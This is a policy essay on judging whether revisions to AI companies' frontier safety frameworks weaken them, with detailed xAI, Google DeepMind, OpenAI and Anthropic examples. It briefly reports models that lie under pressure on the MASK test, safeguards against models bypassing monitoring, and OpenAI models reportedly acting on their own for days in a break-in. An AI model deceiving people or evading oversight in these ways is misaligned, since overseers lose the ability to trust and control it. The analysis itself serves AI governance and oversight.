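Researchers disagree about when Google adopted such a clause. Stelling and colleagues report that version 2.0 of Google's framework had none and that Google added one in version 3.0. Williams and colleagues quote one from version 2.0, in which Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. They say Google removed that line from version 3.0 but kept a narrower comparison for security. The quotation suggests that Williams and colleagues are right about version 2.0.

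### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical threshold can also leave a reviewer unsure what the rule is. xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 made a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK a condition of "system deployment". MASK compares a model's answer under pressure to lie with its answer to a neutral question, which shows what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

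Six days later xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers the coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI never mentions the limit in the card, let alone claims that it didn't apply, which is the defense Gallagher reports. It writes that the result raises no "serious concerns" because the model is for coding and xAI doesn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet xAI also acknowledges that people can use the model as a general chatbot, and gives this as its reason for running the tests.

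The framework's wording supports xAI's critics. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on a computer than for one that only talks. If xAI wanted an exception, it could have written one into the limit. An exception might be defensible, because xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model read files and run code, so the score may not reflect how honestly the model behaves during programming work.

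The limit also didn't specify which model settings it applied to. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that another xAI model has a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it doesn't, so that model would meet the limit only when it reasons first.

It is also unclear when deployment begins. When xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, it said it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic" and had since replaced it with several updated versions. So people were using the model at about the time xAI published the limit. xAI ran MASK on the final version, and the model card gives no scores for the earlier ones.

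xAI didn't clarify any of this when it revised the framework. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) repeated the limit in the same words, in a document that it said complied with the law. A release above 50 per cent could then have exposed the company to a penalty, and a court might have had to decide which models the limit covered.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, then used a "modified version" of MASK. The framework didn't specify a version, so a reader couldn't tell whether the 50 per cent limit applied to the modified test. A model could cross the limit because the questions had changed.

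xAI's current framework, in effect since 30 June 2026, has no MASK limit and no other numerical threshold for acceptable risk. xAI still trains its models against deception and tests for it, but the published rule is now only that the risks must be acceptable.

Rules without numbers can also be unclear about when they apply. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, which appeared to require safeguards against misalignment under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test whether a model can work that independently, so even on OpenAI's reading it would be hard to tell when the safeguards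 became mandatory.

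## Does vague wording make change screening impossible?

Some AI safety frameworks are so vague that change control may seem unable to work for them. The argument has three premises:

1. Screening compares a proposed change with a baseline.
2. If the baseline has no definite meaning, the comparison has no answer.
3. AI developers' frameworks have no definite meaning.

If the premises were true, nobody could screen changes to a framework. The first premise only describes what screening is. The third is exaggerated, because frameworks also contain definite rules, such as xAI's former limit on answering restricted questions. But many important thresholds are vague, so the argument mostly depends on the second premise.

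### Vague tests and vague baselines

Other regulators already use vague wording to screen changes. A reactor licensee asks whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, and an aircraft manufacturer asks whether a change has an "appreciable effect" on strength.

But these vague words appear in the criterion, the test engineers apply to a difference once they have found it, while the baseline is specific. If a drawing shows a bracket 4 millimetres thick and the manufacturer proposes 3.8, everyone agrees that the bracket becomes 5 per cent thinner, and they argue only about whether that is appreciable. If the drawing asked for "a sturdy bracket", they might not agree that the new bracket differed from the approved one at all. A threshold such as "heightened risk" leaves the baseline vague in the same way, so the success of reactor and aircraft regulation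 doesn't refute the second premise.

### How the NRC replaced the "margin of safety"

A vague criterion can cause disagreement even when the baseline is specific. Before the 1999 rewrite of 50.59, a licensee needed approval for a change that reduced "the margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". The rule didn't define a margin of safety, and licensees and NRC staff read the phrase differently.

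Suppose a reactor's containment building has a design limit of 60 pounds per square inch. The safety report calculates that the worst accident would produce 50, and engineers expect the building to fail at about 120. A modification would raise the calculated pressure to 54. If the margin is the distance from the design limit to the point of failure, it stays at about 60, and the licensee can go ahead without approval. If the margin is the distance from the calculated pressure to the design limit, it falls from 10 to 6, and the licensee needs approval.

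The NRC replaced this test with two of the eight criteria in the current rule. The first covers changes that would exceed or alter a design basis limit for a barrier, such as the 60 pounds here, and the second covers departures from a method of evaluation. In the example, 54 is below 60 and the limit stays the same, so neither criterion requires an amendment. If the engineers got 54 only by switching to a more lenient calculation, the second criterion would apply.

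Licensees still screened changes under the old wording, but different people could reach different conclusions about the same change. The NRC could fix this by tying the test to limits and methods that the plants had already recorded. A regulator could not do the same with an AI safety framework that records no such limits.

### Comparing two vague rules

The second premise also fails, because a reviewer who compares a developer's revised framework with the old one can sometimes tell which is weaker without knowing exactly what either requires.

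Suppose a company promises that it "will" install a filter if a model poses a heightened risk, and then changes "will" to "may". The term "heightened risk" is vague. One reader might think it means that novices can complete 30 per cent of the steps in a laboratory task, and another might think it means 50 per cent. Whichever figure is right, the old rule required a filter at that level of risk and the new rule only permits one. A reviewer can therefore conclude that the rule has become weaker without deciding what "heightened risk" means.

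Some philosophers treat vague words in general this way. On their view, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. Applied to a revision, the idea gives three possible verdicts:

- A change is a reduction if the new rule is weaker on every reasonable reading, or if it replaces something that outsiders could measure with something they can't.
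- A change is neutral if the new rule is at least as strict on every reasonable reading.
- A change is undecidable if the answer depends on the reading.

The method assumes that the vague words keep the same meaning in both versions. If the company also starts to interpret "heightened" more leniently, comparing the texts won't reveal that change.

### Google DeepMind's revision of 2025

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, says that version covers misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind published version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 22 September.

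Both versions have a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 compared the pace of progress with "2020–2024 rates" and gave a figure of 2x. In version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold if people have used it to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

If AI progress averaged 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024, doubling it would mean 20 points a year. Under the new wording, a reader who starts counting in 2015 might find a historical rate of 6, while one who includes two fast recent years might find 14. Doubling gives 12 or 28, and "substantially" might not mean doubling. The reviewer can't tell whether the threshold has gone up or down, but she can see that Google removed a figure and a period that outsiders could have checked, which makes the change a reduction.

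Replacing a number with a vague phrase is easy to detect, but it makes later revisions harder to screen. If Google then replaced "historical rates" with "recent trends", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the threshold had risen or fallen, and she couldn't flag a missing number because the old wording had none. In that case the second premise would be correct. Even if the new wording were more specific, such as "3x the 2025 rate", she couldn't tell whether the rule had become stricter.

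The table covers this change and four others.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that speed up AI research | 2x, compared with 2020–2024 rates | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Reduction |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | An exploratory threshold with a recommended level of security | Neutral |
| Large internal deployments of models that speed up AI research | Safety case reviews covered external releases | Google also reviews a safety case before these deployments | Neutral |
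| Other developers | Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones | Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models | Undecidable |
| Acceptable risk | Less detail | Criteria for accepting a model's risks, introduced with "if, for example" | Undecidable |

Google dropped a broad condition about other developers, but version 3.0 contains a more explicit comparison with other models. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It applies this reasoning to safeguards against misuse as well as to security, so the comparison is broader than Williams and colleagues described. Whether the comparison is weaker than the old condition depends on how often Google would have used each.

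The criteria for acceptable risk are also hard to judge. Flynn and colleagues presented "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as an improvement, and readers learn more about how Google decides. But the phrase "if, for example" lets Google accept a model's risks on grounds it doesn't list.

People can screen a revision only if they know about it. Google DeepMind lists the date of every version on its website, including version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, which added a lower capability level to spot less extreme risks early. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was the only one that Google published without a press release.

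### xAI's revision of 2025

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 20 February 2025 and replaced it on 20 August. The clearest changes concern emergencies. In the draft, if xAI learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. In August, xAI wrote that it "may" do so if it determines that this is warranted. It changed "would" to "may" in three other steps too.

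| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling law enforcement about an imminent threat | Would do so immediately | May do so, if xAI determines that it is warranted | Reduction |
| Revoking the access of users involved | Would take steps to do so | May take steps to do so | Reduction |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | Would do so | May do so | Reduction |
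| Reviewing what went wrong afterwards | Would do so | May do so | Reduction |
| Adequate safeguards | Adequate "only if" the model stays within the stated thresholds | The need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results | Reduction |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Internal and external teams will make them | No promise to use external teams | Reduction |
| Material changes to benchmarks or thresholds | Will publish them within a reasonable period | No such promise | Reduction |
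| Dishonesty | A placeholder, with 50 per cent as an example | A limit of less than 1 in 2 | Neutral |
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | Current models too | Neutral |
| Security against theft by criminals | Intends to have adequate standards | Claims to have them | Neutral |
| Example of releasing a model with a high hacking risk | Release overall might do more good than harm | Release to certain trusted parties might | Neutral |
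| Dangerous knowledge | Placeholder limits on six tests | One limit on how often the model answers restricted questions | Undecidable |
| Trusted users who may get answers to dangerous requests | Will allow some, such as safety auditors | May allow some, such as auditors or large business customers | Undecidable |
| Power-seeking and similar values | Placeholder limits on tests that xAI might use | Replaced by a test for flattery, with no limit | Undecidable |
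| When safeguards must be ready | Before "broad internal or external deployment" | Criteria for "system deployment" | Undecidable |

xAI could object that "would" was never a promise. The February document was a draft for future models, so the word may only have described what a later policy might contain. But when xAI wrote that policy, it could have changed "would" to "will". The August steps are still weaker than the ones xAI proposed, even though the August framework as a whole was in force and the draft wasn't. A reviewer who only counted changed words would overlook this improvement.

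She would also be wrong to treat every change from "will" to "may" as a reduction. In the clause on trusted users, "will" promised an exception to the safeguards, so "may" makes the exception less certain. But xAI also added large business customers to its examples of who might benefit. The draft introduced its examples with "such as", so it might already have allowed business customers.

We can't tell whether the limits on dangerous knowledge became stricter or looser, because the two versions measure different things. The draft gave 15 per cent as an example of a limit on a virology test, although expert virologists average 22.1 per cent and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4. The August limit concerns how often a model answers restricted questions. A model that scores well on the virology test but refuses almost every dangerous request could exceed the draft's limit and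 meet the August one. A model that scores poorly but tries to answer every request could do the opposite.

### What the counts mean

The two tables contain 8 reductions, 6 neutral changes and 6 undecidable ones, so a reviewer can reach a verdict on 14 of the 20 changes even though many of the rules are vague. Counting xAI's four emergency steps as one change makes it 11 of 17. The tables cover selected passages rather than every edit, and another reader might classify some changes differently. For example, anyone who thinks xAI would have adopted the proposed limits on power-seeking would count their deletion as a reduction. But if vague wording made screening impossible, nobody could reach any of these verdicts, and the four emergency steps alone are enough to refute that.

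Undecidable changes don't make screening impossible either, because a reviewer only has to decide whether a change needs closer examination, not whether it is acceptable. Under the NRC's guidance, a change with inconclusive effects goes on to a full evaluation. A reviewer who applied the same rule to the frameworks would send on 14 of the 20 changes (the 8 reductions and the 6 undecidable ones) and let the other 6 pass.

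Vague wording makes screening less useful. If a framework became so vague that the reviewer couldn't decide most edits, the reviewer would send nearly everything on.

### When conduct changes but the text doesn't

A more serious limitation of comparing texts is that, under a discretionary clause, a company can change what it does without changing its framework. Suppose xAI shuts down a dangerous system within an hour in March and leaves a similar one running in June. Both decisions are consistent with "may temporarily fully shut down", so someone reviewing revisions would have nothing to screen.

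xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), its current framework, has a definite rule and a discretionary one side by side. xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and adds that it "may also conduct" smaller evaluations. If it skipped the annual assessment, it would break its own rule. If it had been running the smaller evaluations every month and stopped, it would break no rule, although it might learn about a dangerous ability many months later.

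A clause can also leave room for discretion without using "may", as the dispute over Gemini 3's Deep Think mode shows. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it needn't repeat the steps of a risk assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Google can therefore argue that it followed the framework by relying on an earlier model's evaluations, and the Midas Project can argue that performance had risen too much for those evaluations to still be appropriate. The framework's text was the same before and after the update.

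xAI's limit on dishonesty was different, because outsiders could check each release against it. According to Gallagher, xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

To detect a change in conduct under a discretionary clause, a reviewer needs a record of what the company did before. The NRC found the early refueling at Millstone by comparing the plant's history with its safety report. With such a record, a reviewer might see that an AI company had evaluated every update for two years and then released one without an evaluation. The company might have had a good reason, but the reviewer would know to ask for it.

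### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

People sometimes disagree about whether a rule has changed. This happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and treated as High for cybersecurity. The dispute concerned one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, the row's safeguards include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no further condition.

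The condition that OpenAI relied on is in the column that describes the risks. There OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's control over all other risks. It defines this capability as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

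OpenAI reads this condition as applying to the safeguards too. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and said it would clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading is defensible. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row about a model escaping control involves autonomy, so OpenAI could have meant the condition to apply to the safeguard too.

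The critics' reading still seems more natural, because OpenAI put the condition next to the risk and left it out of the requirement. The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a safeguards report on misalignment when a model is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row covered only autonomous models, it would add fairly little to that entry, though installing safeguards is a different duty from writing a report. In April 2025, when the framework appeared, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* singled out cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards, and its author had no stake in the later dispute.

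OpenAI's reading also depends on long-range autonomy, which it could measure only with substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it on difficult hacking problems. This doesn't prove that the model could carry out a whole attack alone. But OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

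If the critics are right, OpenAI probably lacked the safeguards it needed. It was monitoring its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### The charge and what followed

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars and become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It said that the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

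The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on tests of working independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

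Two later events made the dispute more important without resolving it. In May, OpenAI made the less specific Frontier Governance Framework its framework under SB 53, so a similar dispute about a later model would probably concern only OpenAI's voluntary rules. In the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI's models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). His question was fair even on OpenAI's reading of the framework.

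The internal monitoring that OpenAI described in November has moved its practice closer to what the critics wanted. But OpenAI has apparently not published its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, so the disputed wording remains.

### Is a clarification a change?

OpenAI described its note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, in which case nothing changed. The critics read it as removing a duty that had applied to every High cybersecurity model without long-range autonomy. The note does not make OpenAI's duties stricter on any reasonable reading.

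A reviewer can therefore screen the note without deciding who is right. It might be a reduction and can't be an improvement, so she should send it on for a closer look. She could use the same approach for other clarifications. If a company announces that it meant the weakest plausible version of a vague rule, readers who expected more have lost something, even if the company did mean that all along.

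Clarifications can also make a rule stricter. A model reaches one version of OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold if it can develop working attacks "of all severity levels" on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. After the Hugging Face incident, Johnston told Nolan that the models might not qualify, because they might not have shown they could exploit the most severe kind of flaw. In September, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its summary of the threshold left out the severity levels. If OpenAI applied the summary as the rule, a model could reach the threshold sooner. But OpenAI didn't announce a change, and it may have intended the summary only as a plain-language description.

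A company that wants to avoid such disputes can publish its interpretation before it needs to rely on it. OpenAI published its note with the model that would benefit from it. The company deserves some credit for openness, since it could have said nothing. But the timing gave it an interest in how the wording was interpreted, and outsiders had no chance to object before the release.

### Who could settle the meaning?

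Reactor licensees also interpret vague rules in ways that suit them, and their trade association wrote NEI 96-07, the guide to 50.59. But the NRC endorsed the guide, so a licensee can cite an interpretation the regulator has accepted.

When the NRC rewrote 50.59 in 1999, it defined important terms in the rule itself, although a few commenters thought that endorsing the industry guide would be enough. One commenter objected that any later change in interpretation would then require a new rulemaking. Rulemaking is slow, but requiring it prevents a licensee from redefining "change" when it wants to make one. The NRC left more detailed interpretations to the guidance and delayed the new rule until 90 days after issuing that guidance, so licensees knew how the regulator read the rule before they had to follow it.

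The NRC also decided in advance that one rewording was harmless, so engineers didn't have to guess whether the old and new terms meant different things. It dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" from 50.59, but many plants still used the term in their technical specifications. The NRC said that replacing it there would be an editorial change with no practical effect, so licensees could wait until they needed an amendment for something else.

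Nobody has this role for AI safety frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can interpret the Preparedness Framework, but it is part of the company. If California's Attorney General sued a company under SB 53, a court would have to interpret its framework, but that could take years and would happen only after the company had acted. The result is also hard to predict, because a framework under SB 53 has something in common with both a contract and a law. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they may read an ambiguous law in favor of the person it would punish.

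## How could a usable baseline for an AI safety framework be set?

An AI developer could settle much of what its framework means before anyone disputes it, mostly by editing its existing rules. It would separate them into individual commitments and add the details a reviewer would need to notice a change.

### Preparing the text

The company starts by choosing one authoritative version of its framework. If it has both a voluntary policy and a compliance document, it states which one prevails when they conflict. When the framework refers to another document, it gives that document's version and date.

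It then breaks the text into numbered commitments. A sentence such as "We will evaluate models before release and share the results with outside experts" contains two commitments, which might become numbers 12 and 13. If the company later drops the second and never reuses its number, the gap after 12 shows that a commitment is missing.

Some commitments are too abstract to check as written. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider how an independent outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. One option is to turn each commitment into an objective with specific controls. For example, if the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release, the controls could include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of how people might misuse the model,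 and a meeting about the safety case after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls.

A company could have every control in place and still miss the objective, for example if the two employees never opened the safety case. The baseline should therefore include the objective as well as the controls.

Controls are less useful when nobody can specify a good result in advance, as with forecasts of when models will reach a threshold. For such cases, Homewood and colleagues describe a five-level scale for how well a company carries out a process. At the second level, the company repeats its forecasts on a regular cycle. At the third level, which is a common target, it consistently follows a fully documented process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. A reviewer could see a drop from the third level to the second, although the forecasts might be wrong at either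 level.

Next, the company should mark as binding the commitments its safety argument relies on, as with established conditions for drugs. It must also decide what to do with optional clauses. For example, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues suggest specifying when it would do so. A binding version might require an outside opinion whenever two internal assessors disagree. If the company doesn't want that duty, it can label the clause as supporting information so that nobody relies on it.

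Each threshold also needs a test, a value, the test conditions and a list of the models it covers. xAI's former limit on dishonesty had only a test and a value.

The company should also keep a dated record of official interpretations and apply each one only to models it begins evaluating afterwards. Under that rule, OpenAI could have published its reading of the autonomy condition with GPT-5.3-Codex but couldn't have applied it to that model.

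Some questions will remain undecided. In 2023, OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first Preparedness Framework as "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. That was honest, but Homewood and colleagues point out that such wording makes compliance hard to judge. A company can list each open question with a default that applies until it settles the question. If the default is the stricter reading, the company has a reason to do so.

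Finally, the company states when the baseline expires and what happens then. If a rule lapses, a company that dislikes it can escape it by waiting. It is safer to keep the old rule in force, or apply a stricter one, until the company publishes a replacement.

### A worked entry

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", doesn't define progress, the historical period, or how much faster counts as substantial. The following example uses invented values to show how a company could define them.

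The company measures progress by how much computing it needs to train a small model to a fixed test score. From 2020 to 2024, better training methods cut that amount by two-thirds each year. The company sets its threshold at twice that pace, which means a two-thirds cut in six months.

Even the "2x" in Google's earlier version would have needed this kind of explanation. One reader might double a threefold yearly improvement to get sixfold, while another might count two threefold improvements a year, which multiply to ninefold. A 2.7-fold improvement in six months, or about 7.3-fold a year, would cross the sixfold threshold but not the ninefold one.

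| Part of the entry | Commitment 14 (all values invented) |
|---|---|
| Status | Binding |
| Commitment | If progress reaches the threshold, the company will limit each covered model to 50 employees until its safety committee accepts a safety case for wider internal use |
| Models covered | Every model that more than 50 employees use for AI research, including unreleased models |
| Test | The computing needed to train the company's standard small model to 60 points on version 2 of a reasoning test |
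| Historical rate | A threefold improvement a year, the average for 2020–2024 |
| Threshold | At least a threefold improvement within six months |
| Conditions | Every quarter, one team compares the best current training method with the best one from six months earlier, on the same hardware |
| Official interpretation | An improvement counts whatever caused it |
| Undecided | Whether methods published by other companies count; until the company decides, they do |
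| Expiry | 31 December 2027; if the company has no replacement by then, it treats the threshold as reached |

Suppose that in July the team needs 900 units of computing with January's method and 360 with the current one. The improvement is 2.5-fold, which is below the threshold. In October it needs 600 units with April's method and 180 with the current one. The improvement is 3.3-fold, so the limit of 50 employees applies.

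The entry is broader than Google's wording, which concerns progress that people achieve by using the model. The entry's limit would apply even if progress sped up because the company had hired 200 more researchers. To show that the model was responsible, the company would have to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without it, and the company would have a stake in the result. The test also detects an acceleration only after it has begun. For an earlier warning, the company could time researchers on the same tasks with and without the model.

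The details let a reviewer judge later edits.

| Later edit | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The threshold rises from threefold to fourfold | The rule is weaker |
| The historical period becomes 2022–2026, when methods improved fivefold a year | The rule is weaker, because "twice the historical rate" now means fivefold in six months |
| The company measures over a year instead of six months, with a ninefold threshold | The rule is weaker, because a ninefold year must include a half-year that is at least threefold, but a threefold half-year can fall within a slower year |
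| The rule covers only models with more than 500 users | The rule is weaker, because models with 51 to 500 users are no longer covered |
| Version 3 of the reasoning test replaces version 2 | The effect is undecidable until the company tries both versions with the same training methods |

Under Google's wording, a company could make any of the first three changes without editing the text. But even with the full entry, a reviewer can't tell whether a threefold improvement is a safe threshold.

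### Who could accept it?

If a board committee had to approve changes to the framework, the managers who want to release a model could not rewrite it on their own. This would make the baseline somewhat harder to change, but the committee is part of the company and could approve a weaker version the same day.

An outside auditor could add an independent record of the framework's text and how the company applied it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review is enough to help set the baseline, because the auditor has to work from a particular version and can identify it in the report. The auditor can also list the commitments that are too vague to check. But if the company announces only that a review took place, outsiders don't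 learn which version the auditor used.

An auditor's background affects which changes she is likely to notice. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews but low for AI expertise, and rate AI evaluation organizations the other way round. An accountant might notice that a control had disappeared, while an evaluator might notice that a new test was easier than the old one. The paper therefore suggests combining the two kinds of auditor.

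Auditors can't prevent a company from changing its rules, and they may be lenient to keep a large client. Impartial auditors may also be hard to find. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's employees have many social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside review only at a very high capability level, though Karnofsky wrote that the company was already arranging a review of its current risk report.

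Only a public authority could fix the baseline as firmly as a reactor's, by requiring the company to get the authority's agreement before switching to a new version. The authority could also issue interpretations that the company couldn't revise. Karnofsky doubts that government agencies will want to comment publicly on particular companies' risk practices. But an agency could keep the official, dated copy of each framework without judging it, which would at least establish which version applied on a given day.

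### Do fixed commitments distort judgment?

Perhaps nobody knows enough yet to write good commitments. Anthropic cited a related problem when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that the level of risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

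Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, explains the incentive in more detail, though he says the views are his own and not Anthropic's. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross two of the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit, so he felt pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

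A single threshold also depends on clear evidence that a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite an expensive randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

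Commitments can also misdirect effort. Anthropic's security standard led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller security improvements as a result. He adds that employees who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter rather than its spirit.

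These arguments deserve serious consideration because Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, although he also works for a company that benefits from more flexibility. But he mainly objects to what the old policy required after a model crossed a threshold. A company can define a threshold precisely and attach a milder consequence to it. Commitment 14 could require a public report instead of limiting who uses the model. Employees would then have less reason to argue that the model was just below the threshold.

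Anthropic did something similar in version 3.0. It now publishes risk reports on the current level of risk and a separate roadmap of safety goals it considers achievable. Another section lists, as recommendations, the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need. Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest in the risk reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences.

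Some of Karnofsky's evidence favors more precise wording. Anthropic's employees disagreed about whether the security standard required the company to stop skilled insiders with authorized access from stealing model weights. Karnofsky thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available, but Anthropic probably met the lower standard, without that requirement, even without the data limits. With an official interpretation, employees could have known which standard they were working toward.

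Karnofsky also describes a baseline that worked. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report explaining why its new safeguards met its standard. When employees later discussed changing the safeguards, they often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't rule out any particular change.

A company can fix a baseline and still revise it later. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is wrong. To do that, they need the old text, the new text and the company's reasons. Openness about changes was also part of the original idea for such policies. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, a forum post explaining the idea, includes the question of how a developer ensures that changes to its policy "don't happen in a rushed or opaque way".

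Critics doubt that this is enough. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky had already answered part of this in his post. He doesn't accept that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, because he began pushing for this revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He wants revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one was.

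The critics are right that a replaceable baseline can't guarantee a pause. It can only ensure that a company leaves a record when it weakens a written rule. A company should be clear about whether it is offering a guaranteed pause or only a record, because people may rely on the promise of a pause when they choose where to work or which laws to support.

A baseline can also be provisional, like the interim safety documents at the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. A developer could start with cautious values and a date for reviewing them. It could leave questions about much more capable models on its undecided list, since it is most likely to get those wrong. But a very strict default for those questions would recreate the pressure Karnofsky describes. Outside review might be a better default than a pause, because employees could admit they were unsure without stopping the company's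 work.

### When the test expires

Even if a baseline entry is well written, models can become too capable for its test to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It found that only 5 of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

Suppose a framework required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded at half of all tasks of that length. A model exactly at the threshold would have about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least four of the five tasks, and the same chance of passing at most one. So even if the company never changed the threshold or its wording, it could still be unable to tell whether the model had crossed it.

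A baseline entry can specify when its test expires, such as when a model scores above 90 per cent or when fewer than 20 tasks remain near the threshold. Before then, the company runs the old and new tests on the same models. If a model that scores 60 on the old test scores 35 on the new one, a threshold of 60 should become about 35. If the company chose 45 instead, a reviewer would know that it had relaxed the rule while replacing the test.

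The company has to compare scores on the old and new tests early, because once every model it can still run scores 95 on the old test, it can no longer tell which new score corresponds to 60.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It might last longer as a measure than ordinary tests.

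OpenAI reports log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct next token a 37 per cent probability would have a log-perplexity of about 0.99. At 47 per cent, the figure would be about 0.76.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer open mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

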